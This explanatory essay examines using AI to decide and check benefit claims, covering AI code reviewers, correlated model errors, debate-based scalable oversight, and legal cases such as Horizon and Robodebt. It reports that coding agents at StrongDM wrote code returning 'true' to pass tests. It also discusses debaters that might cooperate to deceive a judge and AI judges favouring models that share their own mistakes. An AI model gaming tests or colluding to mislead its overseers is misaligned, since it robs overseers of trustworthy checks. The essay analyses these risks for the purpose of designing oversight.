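Mathematicians can wait years before they rely on a theorem. In the 54 days between the release of the 722 manuscripts and Infobae's count of the formal proofs, the invented benefits agency would decide about 148,000 claims. (All its figures here are invented.)

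Some of the lessons still apply. The Fermat statement was easy to trust because it matched one already in a public library. The Yang–Mills statement was harder to trust, partly because OpenAI announced what it had proved before outsiders could compare the theorem with the official problem. The agency should therefore write down what its system must do, and collect test claims with agreed answers, before the supplier builds anything. It could also follow Townsend's suggestion and publish a list showing which of the regulation's 400 clauses have a formal proof, which have only tests, and which have neither.

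A mismatch much like the Navier–Stokes one can occur in letters that explain refusals. Suppose the system's code refuses a claimant because of her savings, and a language model that has seen her file writes a letter giving her lodger's rent as the reason. The refusal may be correct, and a formal proof may even cover it, but the letter is false and she will dispute the wrong thing. The agency can test for this by resubmitting the claim with the rent set to zero. If the system still refuses it, the rent was not the reason, or at least not the only one.

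Successful complaints are as poor a measure of error as withdrawn manuscripts. If the system makes 10,000 errors in a million decisions a year and claimants get 300 reversed, counting reversals gives an error rate of 0.03% instead of 1%. A random sample gives a much better estimate in both fields, but the checking is harder at the agency. Two mathematicians who disagree about a proof can usually settle it by going through it line by line, whereas two caseworkers may both read a file correctly and still disagree about whether the claimant had "good cause" for missing an appointment. The agency should have caseworkers decide sampled claims separately and publish how often they disagree, because a measured error rate of 1% means little if experienced staff differ on 5% of the same claims.

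## Using one AI system to check another

Reading the AI's weekly changes would occupy three to six people permanently, so the hypothetical benefits agency will be tempted to give the job to a second AI. (The agency's figures below are also invented.) An *AI reviewer* is an AI system that looks for errors in another system's work. Unlike a proof checker, it guarantees nothing, and it may miss the same errors as the AI that wrote the code. But in 2026 AI reviewers found many defects in human-written software that people had missed for years.

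### What AI reviewers found in human code

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) credits 271 of them to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic at first gave only to selected organisations. The AI tools found one bug that was 15 years old and another that was 20. Fuzzers had missed another bug for years because it appeared only when a table had more than 65,535 rows. Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 as high severity, although an attacker would usually need to combine several such bugs to take over the browser.

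Mozilla had tried the same thing with older models, which raised too many false alarms. The newer tools write and run a test for each suspected bug, and discard it if nothing goes wrong. This works well for memory faults, which crash the program or set off an automatic detector. But no detector would go off if the benefits system counted a lodger's rent as income. The AI reviewer could submit a test claim and quote the clause that the result seems to break, but a caseworker would have to confirm that the reviewer had interpreted the clause correctly.

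Anthropic also used Mythos to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, and the model reported 6,202 vulnerabilities that it rated high or critical. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), security researchers, mostly from independent firms, had examined 1,752 of these by late May. They judged 90.6% to be real and 62.4% to be as serious as the model had rated them. If the researchers started with the most convincing reports, both percentages will be lower for the rest.

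Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, found it suspicious that hardly any of the vulnerabilities had been fixed, and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without details. By Anthropic's count, developers had fixed 75 of the 530 serious ones reported to them. Anthropic had already answered part of this criticism, saying that publishing details of unfixed flaws would help attackers, that most of the usual 90 days for a repair had not yet passed, and that some maintainers had asked it to slow down because they could not keep up.

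The results were less impressive at curl, a program for transferring data that runs on billions of devices. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, its lead developer, Stenberg (2026), describes receiving a report on 178,000 lines of code that listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours' work, his team accepted one, of low severity. Three were false alarms and one was an ordinary bug. Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos was mainly marketing. However, other AI tools had already led to 200 to 300 fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months, so Mythos had fewer defects left to find.

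Outsiders also send security reports to curl, and nearly all of these reports now involve AI to some extent. Stenberg (2026) says in *High-Quality Chaos* that his team confirms a vulnerability in 15% to 16% of them, slightly better than before AI, and that many of the others identify a lesser bug. His team therefore reads six or seven detailed reports for each vulnerability it confirms. He says in a later post, quoted by Willison (2026), that reports arrive four to five times as often as in 2024. AI has made defects much easier to find, but people still have to confirm and repair them. For example, more than 100 people contributed code to Mozilla's effort.

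All these percentages describe false alarms, not how many defects the AI missed. A reviewer that reported only the most obvious bug in each program would have a nearly perfect confirmation rate but be almost useless. Mozilla says it has not yet found all the hidden bugs in Firefox, and nobody knows how many remain.

According to SecurityWeek's *Claude Mythos Finds 271 Firefox Vulnerabilities*, Mozilla also said that an elite human researcher could have found all 271. Stenberg similarly says that AI tools find new examples of familiar kinds of error. Their advantage so far seems to be that they can look everywhere, whereas experts run out of time. Some of what the tools notice would be useful to the agency, such as code that contradicts its own comments or a published standard. But people wrote Firefox and curl. If an AI coded the lodger rule wrongly because it misread the regulation, a similar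 AI reviewing the code may misread it the same way.

### How much a second checker adds

Suppose two checkers each miss a share *m* of the defects in a program. For each checker, count a missed defect as 1 and a found defect as 0. These scores have a variance of *m*(1 − *m*). The correlation *r* between the two checkers' misses is the amount by which the share they both miss exceeds *m*², the share expected by chance, divided by that variance. Rearranging gives

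share missed by both = *m*² + *r* × *m*(1 − *m*).

If two checkers each miss 10% of defects, the first would leave 100 of a system's 1,000 defects undetected. The second would reduce that to 10 if the checkers' misses were independent, but only to 64 if their misses had a correlation (*r*) of 0.6. Any of those 64 defects could affect thousands of claims.

### Programs that fail together

In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. They had 27 programmers at two universities each write, without communicating with one another, a program that decides from points on a radar screen whether to launch an interceptor missile. When Knight and Leveson ran the programs on a million random inputs, several programs failed on the same input significantly more often than chance would explain. A later analysis traced most of the joint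 failures to a few kinds of mistake, mainly in difficult geometry.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026). They gave the original specification to 69 combinations of coding tool, model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed an initial set of 200 tests. On a million further inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, when 115 would have been expected if their failures were independent. Many of the joint failures came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification.

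They then grouped the programs in threes and took the majority answer. A single program failed 387 times on average and a trio 131 times, so voting removed about two-thirds of the failures. If the programs had failed independently, the average trio would have failed about 0.3 times. Of the 17,296 possible trios, 11,844 never failed. The other 5,452 must have averaged about 416 failures, slightly more than a single program. Ron and colleagues call their results the strongest evidence to date that this kind of voting is useful with AI-written programs. That is fair as an average, but an agency that bought one trio would not know whether two of its programs shared a fault.

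Ambiguous specifications cannot fully explain why AI-written programs tend to fail on the same problems. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) used 224 programming-contest problems, each with a precise statement and a single correct behaviour. Voting among five AI-written programs raised the share that passed every test from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the improvement expected if the programs had failed independently. When the same model wrote all the programs, voting gave less than 30% of the expected improvement. Using different models helped more than using different programming languages or instructions.

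### Mistakes that language models share

Language models also make similar mistakes when answering questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong options at random. More accurate models agreed more often on their errors, even when they came from different companies.

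In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Goel, Strüber and colleagues found the same trend with a measure that adjusts for accuracy. When they had AI models mark other models' answers without an answer key, the markers gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after allowing for how accurate those models were. This is a serious problem for code review, because an AI reviewer is likely to approve a mistake it would have made itself.

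A more recent test suggests that the problem persists. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

Neither the 60% nor the 87% is a value of *r*, because both leave out the questions that only one model got wrong. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) measured *r* directly in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*. They asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 which of two answers was better in each of 400 cases with known labels. Each model was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they were wrong together 7.7 times as often as expected by chance.

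Researchers often convert such correlations into an equivalent number of independent judges, *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*), which is 1.4 for these three models. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports 2.2 for a panel of nine, and *SynthAVE* (2026) reports 2.6 for a panel of 21. This number measures how much independent evidence the votes contain, not how accurate the panel is, and the panel of 21 still did better than any of its members.

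Some of this correlation may come from mistakes in the labels, because when a label is wrong, every judge that gives the right answer appears to make the same error. If three judges were each wrong 5% of the time, independently of one another, and 3% of the labels were wrong, their apparent errors would have a correlation of about 0.33. Hossain and colleagues found that randomly changing up to 10% of the labels hardly affected their estimate, but they report this for weaker judges, which make so many errors of their own that a few wrong labels matter much less. The true correlation between the strongest models' errors could therefore be well below 0.56, though it is probably not zero.

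The strong models' errors were much less correlated with those of five older, smaller models, which were right about two-thirds of the time. The average correlation was only 0.07. If two checkers miss shares *m*₁ and *m*₂ of defects, and their misses have correlation *r*, the share they both miss is *m*₁*m*₂ + *r*√(*m*₁(1 − *m*₁)*m*₂(1 − *m*₂)). If these correlations also applied to missed defects, two strong reviewers that each miss 10% would both miss the same 6.0%. Replacing one with a weak reviewer that misses 34% would reduce that share to 4.4%. The weak reviewer would probably raise many more false alarms, so this might not be worth the extra work.

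None of these studies measured how often two AI reviewers miss the same defect in a large program, so the agency can't assume that *r* is either 0.56 or zero for its own system.

### Debate and weaker judges

Reviewing is harder when the reviewer is less capable than the system it reviews. Researchers call this problem scalable oversight. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes it as enabling a weaker system to supervise a stronger one reliably. Irving and colleagues proposed one method, debate, in 2018. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a weaker judge decides which is right.

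Suppose one AI defends an award of £411 and another attacks it. The defender breaks the calculation into parts, and the attacker must pick the part it disputes, say household income. The defender breaks that down into wages, pensions and rent from lodgers, and the attacker picks rent. The judge, who may be a caseworker, has to read only the clause on lodgers. If each round divides the argument into ten parts, six rounds can isolate one step in a million. The judge relies on the attacker to find the weakest step.

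*The Oversight Game* (2025) summarises a proof that, if both sides argue as well as possible, debate lets a judge with limited time answer any question in a class called PSPACE. These are the problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if it would take an impractically long time.

But the judge has to get the last step right, and the attacker has to be able to find the flaw. A dishonest defender might construct a long argument with an error that neither side can locate. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) cites a 2025 analysis by Brown-Cohen and colleagues of when debate remains reliable despite such arguments. The attacker will also probably not challenge an error it shares with the defender, such as counting lodgers' rent as income.

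*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) points out that the theory guarantees accurate judgments only if the debaters have also been trained against the judge until their strategies settle. The paper's own experiments, like earlier ones, used models without that training.

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how a judge's success depends on the gap in general ability between judge and debaters. They used Elo ratings, which come from chess and predict that a player with rating *E*₁ beats one with rating *E*₂ with probability

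1 / (1 + 10^((*E*₂ − *E*₁)/400)).

Engels and colleagues estimate that a judge rated 400 points below the debaters would succeed 51.7% of the time, compared with about 9% for a player that far behind in an ordinary contest. On three of four sets of questions, more capable models were better judges but no better at misleading a judge. On the fourth, ability made little difference to either role. The researchers expect the judge's success rate to fall as the systems become stronger.

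That is much better than 9%, but a judge who chose between the two sides by coin toss would be right half the time. The trend is encouraging because it suggests that improving the judge helps more than improving the debaters hurts. The trend would no longer hold if the debaters cooperated to deceive the judge, which the experiment assumed they would not. The judges were also AI models, so the result is weak evidence of how well a caseworker would judge.

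Engels and colleagues found much lower success rates in the other oversight games they tried, so a good result for debate may not extend to other methods. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) makes a related criticism of earlier debate experiments and proposes a common test of how much each method rewards telling the truth over deceiving the judge.

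### What people decide at StrongDM

StrongDM, a security software company, no longer has people review its code. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* describes the "Software Factory" that three StrongDM engineers announced in February 2026. Their rules forbid people to write or review code. AI agents write the programs, and other AI systems judge whether they work.

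At one point the agents wrote code that just returned "true", which passed the tests without doing anything useful. StrongDM's engineers instead describe, step by step, how a customer would use the software, and hide these scenarios from the agents that write the code. An AI then estimates how often a customer would get what she needed. StrongDM also built working copies of services such as Slack and Jira, so it can run thousands of scenarios an hour without touching the real services.

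People at StrongDM still decide what the software should do, which scenarios to test and what score is good enough. At the benefits agency, the tests could find the lodger error only if somebody included a claimant with a lodger and stated her correct income. If a second AI worked out the expected answer and misread the regulation in the same way as the first, the two answers would match and the test would pass.

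If the system handles 99% of the scenarios correctly, somebody still has to decide whether wrongful refusals are acceptable among the remaining 1%. Somebody also has to check the copies of other services. If the agency's copy of the tax office's system reported earnings differently from the real one, the agency's system could pass every test and most employed claimants would still get the wrong award.

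The Stanford commentary accepts that StrongDM's code may turn out better than human code. The main risk it describes is that when the code fails, nobody will know why or how to repair it, because people will have stopped reading it years earlier. It also warns that the AI that writes the code and the AI that judges it may miss the same errors. It gives no failure rates, so it cannot show whether either problem has occurred.

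### How to measure an AI reviewer

The agency can test an AI reviewer as it would test human auditors, by planting defects, and it could plant 200. People who know the regulation should write many of them, because an AI might favour the kinds of defect that AI finds easily. The agency could also reintroduce real defects that it had already repaired. Some of the planted defects should again be missing exceptions.

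Suppose two reviewers each miss 20 of the 200 defects, and 13 of those are the same. Independent reviewers would both miss about two, or 1%. These reviewers both miss 6.5%, so *r* is (0.065 − 0.01)/0.09, or about 0.6. The 95% confidence interval for the share missed by both runs from roughly 3.5% to 11%. That is too wide to estimate *r* precisely, but it excludes the 1% expected under independence.

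Without planted defects, the agency can badly underestimate how many defects two reviewers have missed. Suppose a system has 1,000 defects and each reviewer finds 900, of which 864 are the same, so that together they find 936. A common way to estimate the total is to multiply the two counts and divide by the overlap, which gives 900 × 900/864, or about 938. The agency would conclude that only one or two defects remained, when 64 did. The estimate is wrong because the method assumes that the reviewers are independent, and here *r* = 0.6.

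Choosing reviewers from different model families is sensible but may not be enough. In *SynthAVE*, errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a family and 0.34 between families. Among the strongest models that Hossain and colleagues tested, the provider made almost no difference. They recommend using a small set of cases with trusted answers to find out which judges share mistakes. Kim and colleagues similarly advise calibrating an AI judge separately for each model it assesses. For the agency, this means testing the reviewer on real defects from the AI that writes its code.

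The agency also has to decide what to do when reviewers disagree. A majority vote could overrule the only reviewer that found a defect. On the questions about Colombian law, at least one of the 15 models was right 98.4% of the time, far more often than the majority. A person could check every disagreement for a correct minority answer, but this could take a lot of time. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, the nine judges were all right on 29% of the items and all wrong on 5%. People would have had to examine up to two-thirds of the items, and would still have missed some that every judge got wrong.

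People need to check a random sample of the work that all the AI reviewers approved, as well as the cases they flagged. If an AI reviewer caught 90% of the system's 10,000 wrong decisions a year, about 1 in 1,000 of the decisions it approved would still be wrong. Staff who checked 3,000 approved decisions would expect to find three errors. If the staff were wrong 2% of the time, they would also dispute about 60 correct decisions, so a second person would have to review each dispute.

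The agency should repeat the planted-defect test whenever it changes either the AI that writes the code or the one that reviews it. Repeating the test takes little work once the defects exist. The supplier should never see the defects, and the agency should replace some each time, because otherwise a new model might have learned the answers in training.

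## Who has the right and the access to challenge a decision

An AI reviewer may find that the system at the invented benefits agency counts lodgers' rent as income, but a claimant who was refused gets her money only if someone with authority changes the decision. Four parties could help get it changed.

| | What they have to find out | Access they need | Money they need | Power to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
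| Claimant | That the agency has decided, why, and how long she has to object | Her own file and the figures the system used | A free appeal, and something to live on meanwhile | None |
| Her expert | Whether the program handled her claim correctly | Logs, known defects, the version used and perhaps the code | A fee, which may exceed the award | None |
| Outside auditor | How often the system errs, and for whom | A random sample of decisions, test runs, code and revision history | A fee that doesn't depend on the findings | Usually none |
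| Regulator or court | Whether the agency broke the law | Legal power to demand all of the above | Public funds and specialist staff | A court can reverse a decision, and a regulator may be able to stop the system |

The claimant can often challenge a refusal without technical knowledge. If the refusal letter puts her weekly income at £230, "including £80 from your lodger", she can quote the clause that exempts a lodger's rent. If it says only that her income is too high, she has to guess what was counted. She needs an expert when the agency disputes the facts, for instance when it insists she received a wage that she never did. At £100 an hour, 40 hours of an expert's time costs £4,000, about what she would lose in a year if the refusal cost her £80 a week. The expense would make more sense if everyone affected by the same defect shared it, but she has no way of knowing who they are.

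### The Post Office Horizon case

The subpostmasters who ran Britain's local post offices lacked almost everything in the table. In 1999 the Post Office introduced Horizon, an accounting system from the technology company Fujitsu, which showed money missing from many branches. The Post Office demanded the money from the subpostmasters and prosecuted many of them for theft, fraud or false accounting. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* counts more than 700 convictions between 2000 and 2015. Lloyd's *Post Office scandal* puts the number wrongly prosecuted at around 1,000. Some went to prison, and some took their own lives.

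A fault at a branch in Dalmellington, Scotland, shows how a shortfall could arise without theft. In 2015 the screen failed to clear after someone recorded a delivery of £8,000 in cash. Each further press of the key recorded the delivery again, until it had been entered four times. According to Horizon, the branch should then have held £24,000 more than it had received.

A subpostmaster who suspected that the computer was wrong had little evidence to show a court. The Post Office controlled the evidence, claimed the money and brought the prosecutions itself. Fujitsu kept a log of known errors. Its staff could also alter branch accounts remotely, though the Post Office denied this for years.

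Outsiders investigated, but for a long time none could make the Post Office accept their findings. The magazine Computer Weekly published the stories of seven subpostmasters in 2009. The Post Office later hired independent investigators, Second Sight, but dismissed them in 2015 and closed its mediation scheme, as Computer Weekly's *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council* recounts. About 550 subpostmasters then sued together, with money from a litigation funder. The Post Office spent more than £100 million of public money opposing them.

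In December 2019 Mr Justice Fraser concluded that software errors in Horizon could have caused shortfalls, according to *The legal rule that computers are presumed to be operating correctly* (Bentham's Gaze). Fujitsu's error log, which the Post Office had resisted disclosing, was an important part of the evidence. The subpostmasters settled for £57.75 million, most of which went on the costs of the case.

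Reversing the convictions took longer. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 of them in April 2021, and Parliament quashed hundreds more by statute in 2024. By 30 September 2026, the government had paid about £1.73 billion to more than 14,000 people. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals* announced independent reviews for people who think they accepted too little, or whom officials had told they lacked the evidence for a fixed offer. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) had also prosecuted about 100 subpostmasters in relation to benefit fraud, with the Post Office's support. Its reviews of those cases were still unfinished in July, according to Computer Weekly's *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026).

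Official investigators have also had trouble getting access. The chair of the public inquiry could not compel the Post Office's former chief lawyer, who lives in Australia, to testify. Rose (2026), in *Legal regulators' Post Office probes "could fail" due to lack of powers*, reported similar concerns about the regulators investigating the other lawyers involved.

### The presumption that computers work

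Until 2000, prosecutors in England and Wales had to prove that a computer was working properly before they could use a document it had produced. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended dropping this requirement. The Post Office had asked for the change. GRIP's *Pressure grows to rethink UK legal stance on computer evidence* describes a 1995 letter in which the Post Office told the Commission that it would otherwise find it difficult to prosecute.

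Courts now presume that a computer was working unless there is evidence to the contrary. Computer Weekly's *The Data Bill* argues that a defendant is unlikely to have such evidence without access to the system. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) says the burden often falls on the party least familiar with the technology. A defendant may also have to suggest a likely fault before a court will order the system's owner to hand over its fault records, even though she would learn of the fault from those records.

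The government asked for views on the presumption in January 2025, but it doubted that this was the main problem. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated* attributes the wrongful convictions to deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence, and points out that changing the presumption would not stop people from misleading a court. It also warns that cases could take longer if prosecutors had to prove that every device worked correctly, because so much evidence is now digital.

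The ministry is right that the Post Office's concealment did much of the damage. But concealment was easier because the Post Office didn't have to prove that Horizon was reliable. If it had been required to, a missing error log would have weakened its own case instead of the defendant's.

The worry about delay also doesn't apply to every reform. Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) sets out an amendment that Baroness Chakrabarti moved in the House of Lords on 10 March 2026. The amendment would have abolished the presumption but let courts admit computer evidence that nobody challenged or could reasonably challenge, so prosecutors would have had to establish reliability only in a genuine dispute. Lord Arbuthnot, who had campaigned for the subpostmasters, quoted a minister's letter saying that France requires digital evidence to be shown to be reliable and unaltered,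 and that Germany requires systems to meet formal test protocols. He said criminal justice in those countries had not ground to a halt.

Chakrabarti withdrew the amendment because the government planned to change the rules of criminal procedure instead. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *1 May 2026 minutes* (2026) record that the committee approved draft changes for ministers to discuss with the peers. The changes seem modest, since the committee's *1 May 2026 agenda* (2026) describes them as encouraging compliance with existing conditions for admitting evidence. One of those conditions, in section 129 of the Criminal Justice Act 2003, requires proof that the information people gave a machine was accurate. That requirement would not have exposed a program that recorded one accurately entered delivery of cash four times.

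*The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026* (Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, 2026) mostly took effect on 5 October, but the part on hearsay did not include even these changes, which the committee had drafted for it. The presumption therefore remained in place despite the year's main attempt to remove it. In the March debate, Baroness Kidron also asked how anyone could contest a computer's mistake without proper access to the system (Parallel Parliament). A rule about which evidence courts may admit would not by itself give anyone that access.

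Software that changes every week would make the presumption even harder to rebut. If the invented agency prosecuted a claimant in December over a claim from March, she would have to show what the March version had done, and the agency would have changed the software nearly 40 times since then.

American rule-makers have considered the opposite approach. Under a draft rule from the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2025), a party that offered machine-generated evidence without an expert would have to show that the evidence met the standard for expert testimony, which requires reliable methods. The rule would exempt simple scientific instruments. The committee's *Meeting Agenda* (2026) shows that the committee had received more than 70 comments by May 2026 and was considering whether to revise the rule, consult again or study it further.

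### Robodebt and MiDAS

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015, looked for benefit recipients who had under-reported their earnings. It divided a person's yearly income from tax records by 26 to get an income for each fortnight. Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, lost her job, and correctly reported no earnings while she was on benefits. The scheme would treat her as having earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including those without work. She would owe money unless she could prove otherwise, perhaps with payslips from years earlier.

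Justice Murphy of the Federal Court approved a settlement over Australia's Robodebt scheme in 2021 and found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. Some of them may have owed something, but averaging their income did not prove it. Members of an appeals tribunal had been saying so in individual cases since 2017. The department neither appealed nor stopped the scheme. The tribunal did not publish those decisions, so other people could not cite them. The government gave way only in 2019, during a test case in the Federal Court.

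Michigan's MiDAS system accused unemployed people of fraud between 2013 and 2015. It sent questionnaires to online accounts that many had stopped checking, and treated a failure to reply as grounds for finding fraud. The penalty could be four times the disputed benefit. When the state's unemployment agency reviewed 22,427 accusations that MiDAS had made without human involvement, it found 93% of them wrong. A later, larger review found that about 85% of the fully automated accusations were wrong, compared with 44% of those in which staff had taken some part.

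Those percentages are shares of accusations, so they can't be compared with the invented agency's 1% of claims. The 44% is also a poor baseline for human error, because staff may have handled different cases and often started from cases the computer had flagged.

People designed all three systems, and none was too complicated to understand. An expert could have explained Robodebt's averaging or the Dalmellington fault in a few sentences. The main problems were who received notice, who held the records and who had to prove what. Code that nobody understood would have added another obstacle, but explaining the code better would not by itself have helped people who never received the accusation.

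### Rights to an explanation in Europe

European Union law gives people some of the protection the subpostmasters lacked. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. An organisation may still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if the person explicitly consents, or if a law authorises them and provides suitable safeguards. A benefits agency would probably rely on such a law. The article covers ordinary code as well as AI, but not decisions in which a person has real influence. An agency might therefore try to avoid it by having a caseworker approve each refusal, though approval without real review should not be enough.

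Article 15 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. The EU's Court of Justice interpreted this right in February 2025, in case C-203/22. A phone company had refused an Austrian customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Providing a complicated formula would not be enough, but explaining how different data would have changed the result might be. A company that claims its method is a trade secret must show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much to disclose.

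"Without your lodger's £80, we would have paid you" is an explanation of this kind. The agency can produce it by running the claim again without that income, and the claimant can use it without seeing any code. But if the rent and her savings would each have disqualified her, removing only one would not change the result, so neither would seem to matter.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act is broader in one respect, because it also applies when a person makes the final decision based on an AI system's output. Whoever uses the system must explain its role and the main elements of the decision. The right to this explanation covers only certain systems the Act classes as high-risk, including those public authorities use to assess eligibility for benefits. These provisions were due to apply from August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that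 an amending law postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to benefits systems, so claimants will probably get little use from Article 86 before then.

The Act may not cover the invented agency. It defines an AI system as one that infers how to generate its outputs, and its preamble excludes programs that execute rules defined solely by people. AI wrote the agency's rules, but the finished program only executes them, so a lawyer could argue either way. A claimant might have a right to an explanation under Article 86 only if a language model decided her claim directly, rather than writing the program that decided it.

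### What auditors can see, and who chooses them

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) sets out the now common distinction between testing an AI system from outside and examining it from inside. An auditor who sees only the system's outputs can submit test claims, estimate an error rate and change one fact at a time to see whether the decision changes. She would soon find the lodger error if she thought to include a lodger in a test claim. But if a hidden rule affected one claim in 100,000, a random set of 10,000 test claims would have about a 10% chance of triggering it.

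The auditor also can't be sure that she is testing the system that claimants face. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to detect official emissions tests and pollute less during them. The agency's supplier could mislead the auditor by accident if it gave her last month's version.

With internal access, she could search the code for every mention of lodgers and use the revision history to find the request that led to the rule. If a language model decided the claims, she could use its internal numbers to search systematically for inputs that make it fail, instead of guessing. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to see documents such as training details and the developer's own test results, which may show whether the developer knew about a problem. They suggest protecting trade secrets by letting auditors work on the developer's premises or through a secure connection.

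Access to a system's internals has limits too. Nobody can yet reliably read a language model's reasons from its internal numbers, and few people are competent to read 500,000 lines of code. An auditor also needs the record of decisions to count the people a defect has harmed.

EU regulators will have stronger powers than most auditors. Under the AI Act, they can demand the source code of a high-risk system, but only if they need it to check compliance and have exhausted other tests or found them insufficient.

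An auditor whom the supplier chooses and pays has a reason to be lenient, because she may want another contract. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested a remedy in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, an experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. The factories normally hired the auditors who measured their pollution. For a randomly chosen group, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund and had others repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then reduced their pollution. Because the researchers made these changes together, it is hard to tell how much each contributed, but the benefits agency could easily copy all of them.

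Two California bills from 2025 proposed other arrangements. AB 1405 would have AI auditors enrol with the state and let people report misconduct by auditors. An early version of SB 813 would have let private bodies approved by the state certify AI systems, and given certified developers a defence in some lawsuits. The defence could encourage companies to accept audits. But if a lenient certifier missed a defect, it could also leave a person injured by that defect worse off than with no audit.

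In 2026, the leading AI companies voluntarily promised to allow outside scrutiny. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026) reports that Anthropic committed to letting third-party evaluators work inside the company, and that OpenAI's chief executive pledged the same. On 29 September, six technology companies signed a White House accord that provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) describes the accord as voluntary and legally unenforceable.

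Embedded evaluators could tell the public a great deal that outsiders can't learn, if the companies let them publish it. But a company could end the arrangement if it found an evaluator inconvenient. These promises also concern the companies' most capable models, not the decisions that other organisations make with them, so someone whose claim was refused could not use either promise to obtain her file.

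### Whether a good record can replace reasons

Some philosophers think people ask too much when they demand explanations from machines. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), Alex John London points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for decades without knowing how it worked, and that they have harmed patients with treatments that made sense in theory. He argues that doctors should therefore judge an AI system by careful tests of its accuracy, and that insisting on an explanation could lead to deaths if the explainable system were less accurate.

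John Zerilli and three colleagues argue in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019) that it is a double standard to require more transparency from algorithms than from people. Nobody can inspect the workings of a judge's brain, and people accept the judge's stated reasons even though those may be incomplete or made up afterwards. This is a good argument against demanding that a machine reveal every internal step, but a weaker one against demanding reasons, since claimants already expect reasons from a caseworker.

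Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, argues that people usually don't have to choose between an accurate model and one they can understand. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019) discusses COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to predict whether defendants will offend again. On data from Florida, a few rules based on age, sex and previous offences predicted new arrests about as accurately as COMPAS did. Rudin also distrusts using a second program to explain a model nobody understands. If the explanation matches the model's behaviour 90% of the time, it is wrong for one person in ten. Her claim that simple models can be just as accurate is strongest for orderly data such as benefit claims, and less certain for images such as mammograms.

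In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), John Danaher argues that to be legitimate, public decisions need procedures that the people affected can understand and take part in, and that opaque algorithms threaten this legitimacy even when they produce better outcomes. London could reply that if the agency kept its staff for the sake of legitimacy, another 30,000 people a year would get a wrong decision, and they might not feel well served by the procedure.

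But London's argument does not easily apply to benefits. Doctors can see whether patients recover after taking aspirin, but nobody learns that a refusal was wrong unless someone examines the claim again, which is much easier when the decision comes with reasons.

A low average error rate is also a poor guide to how many appeals are justified. Suppose the system refuses 200,000 of the million claims, and 9,500 of its 10,000 errors are wrongful refusals. Then 4.75% of refusals are wrong, compared with 1% of all decisions. If wrongly refused claimants are ten times as likely to appeal as correctly refused ones, about one appeal in three is justified. A tribunal that dismissed every appeal because the system is right 99% of the time would be wrong in about a third of its cases.

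In the 2019 trial, the Post Office's expert used statistics in a similar way to argue that Horizon's faults were very unlikely to explain the claimants' losses. The judge rejected the analysis. The claimants were subpostmasters who sued because they had unexplained shortfalls, so they were not a random sample of Horizon's users.

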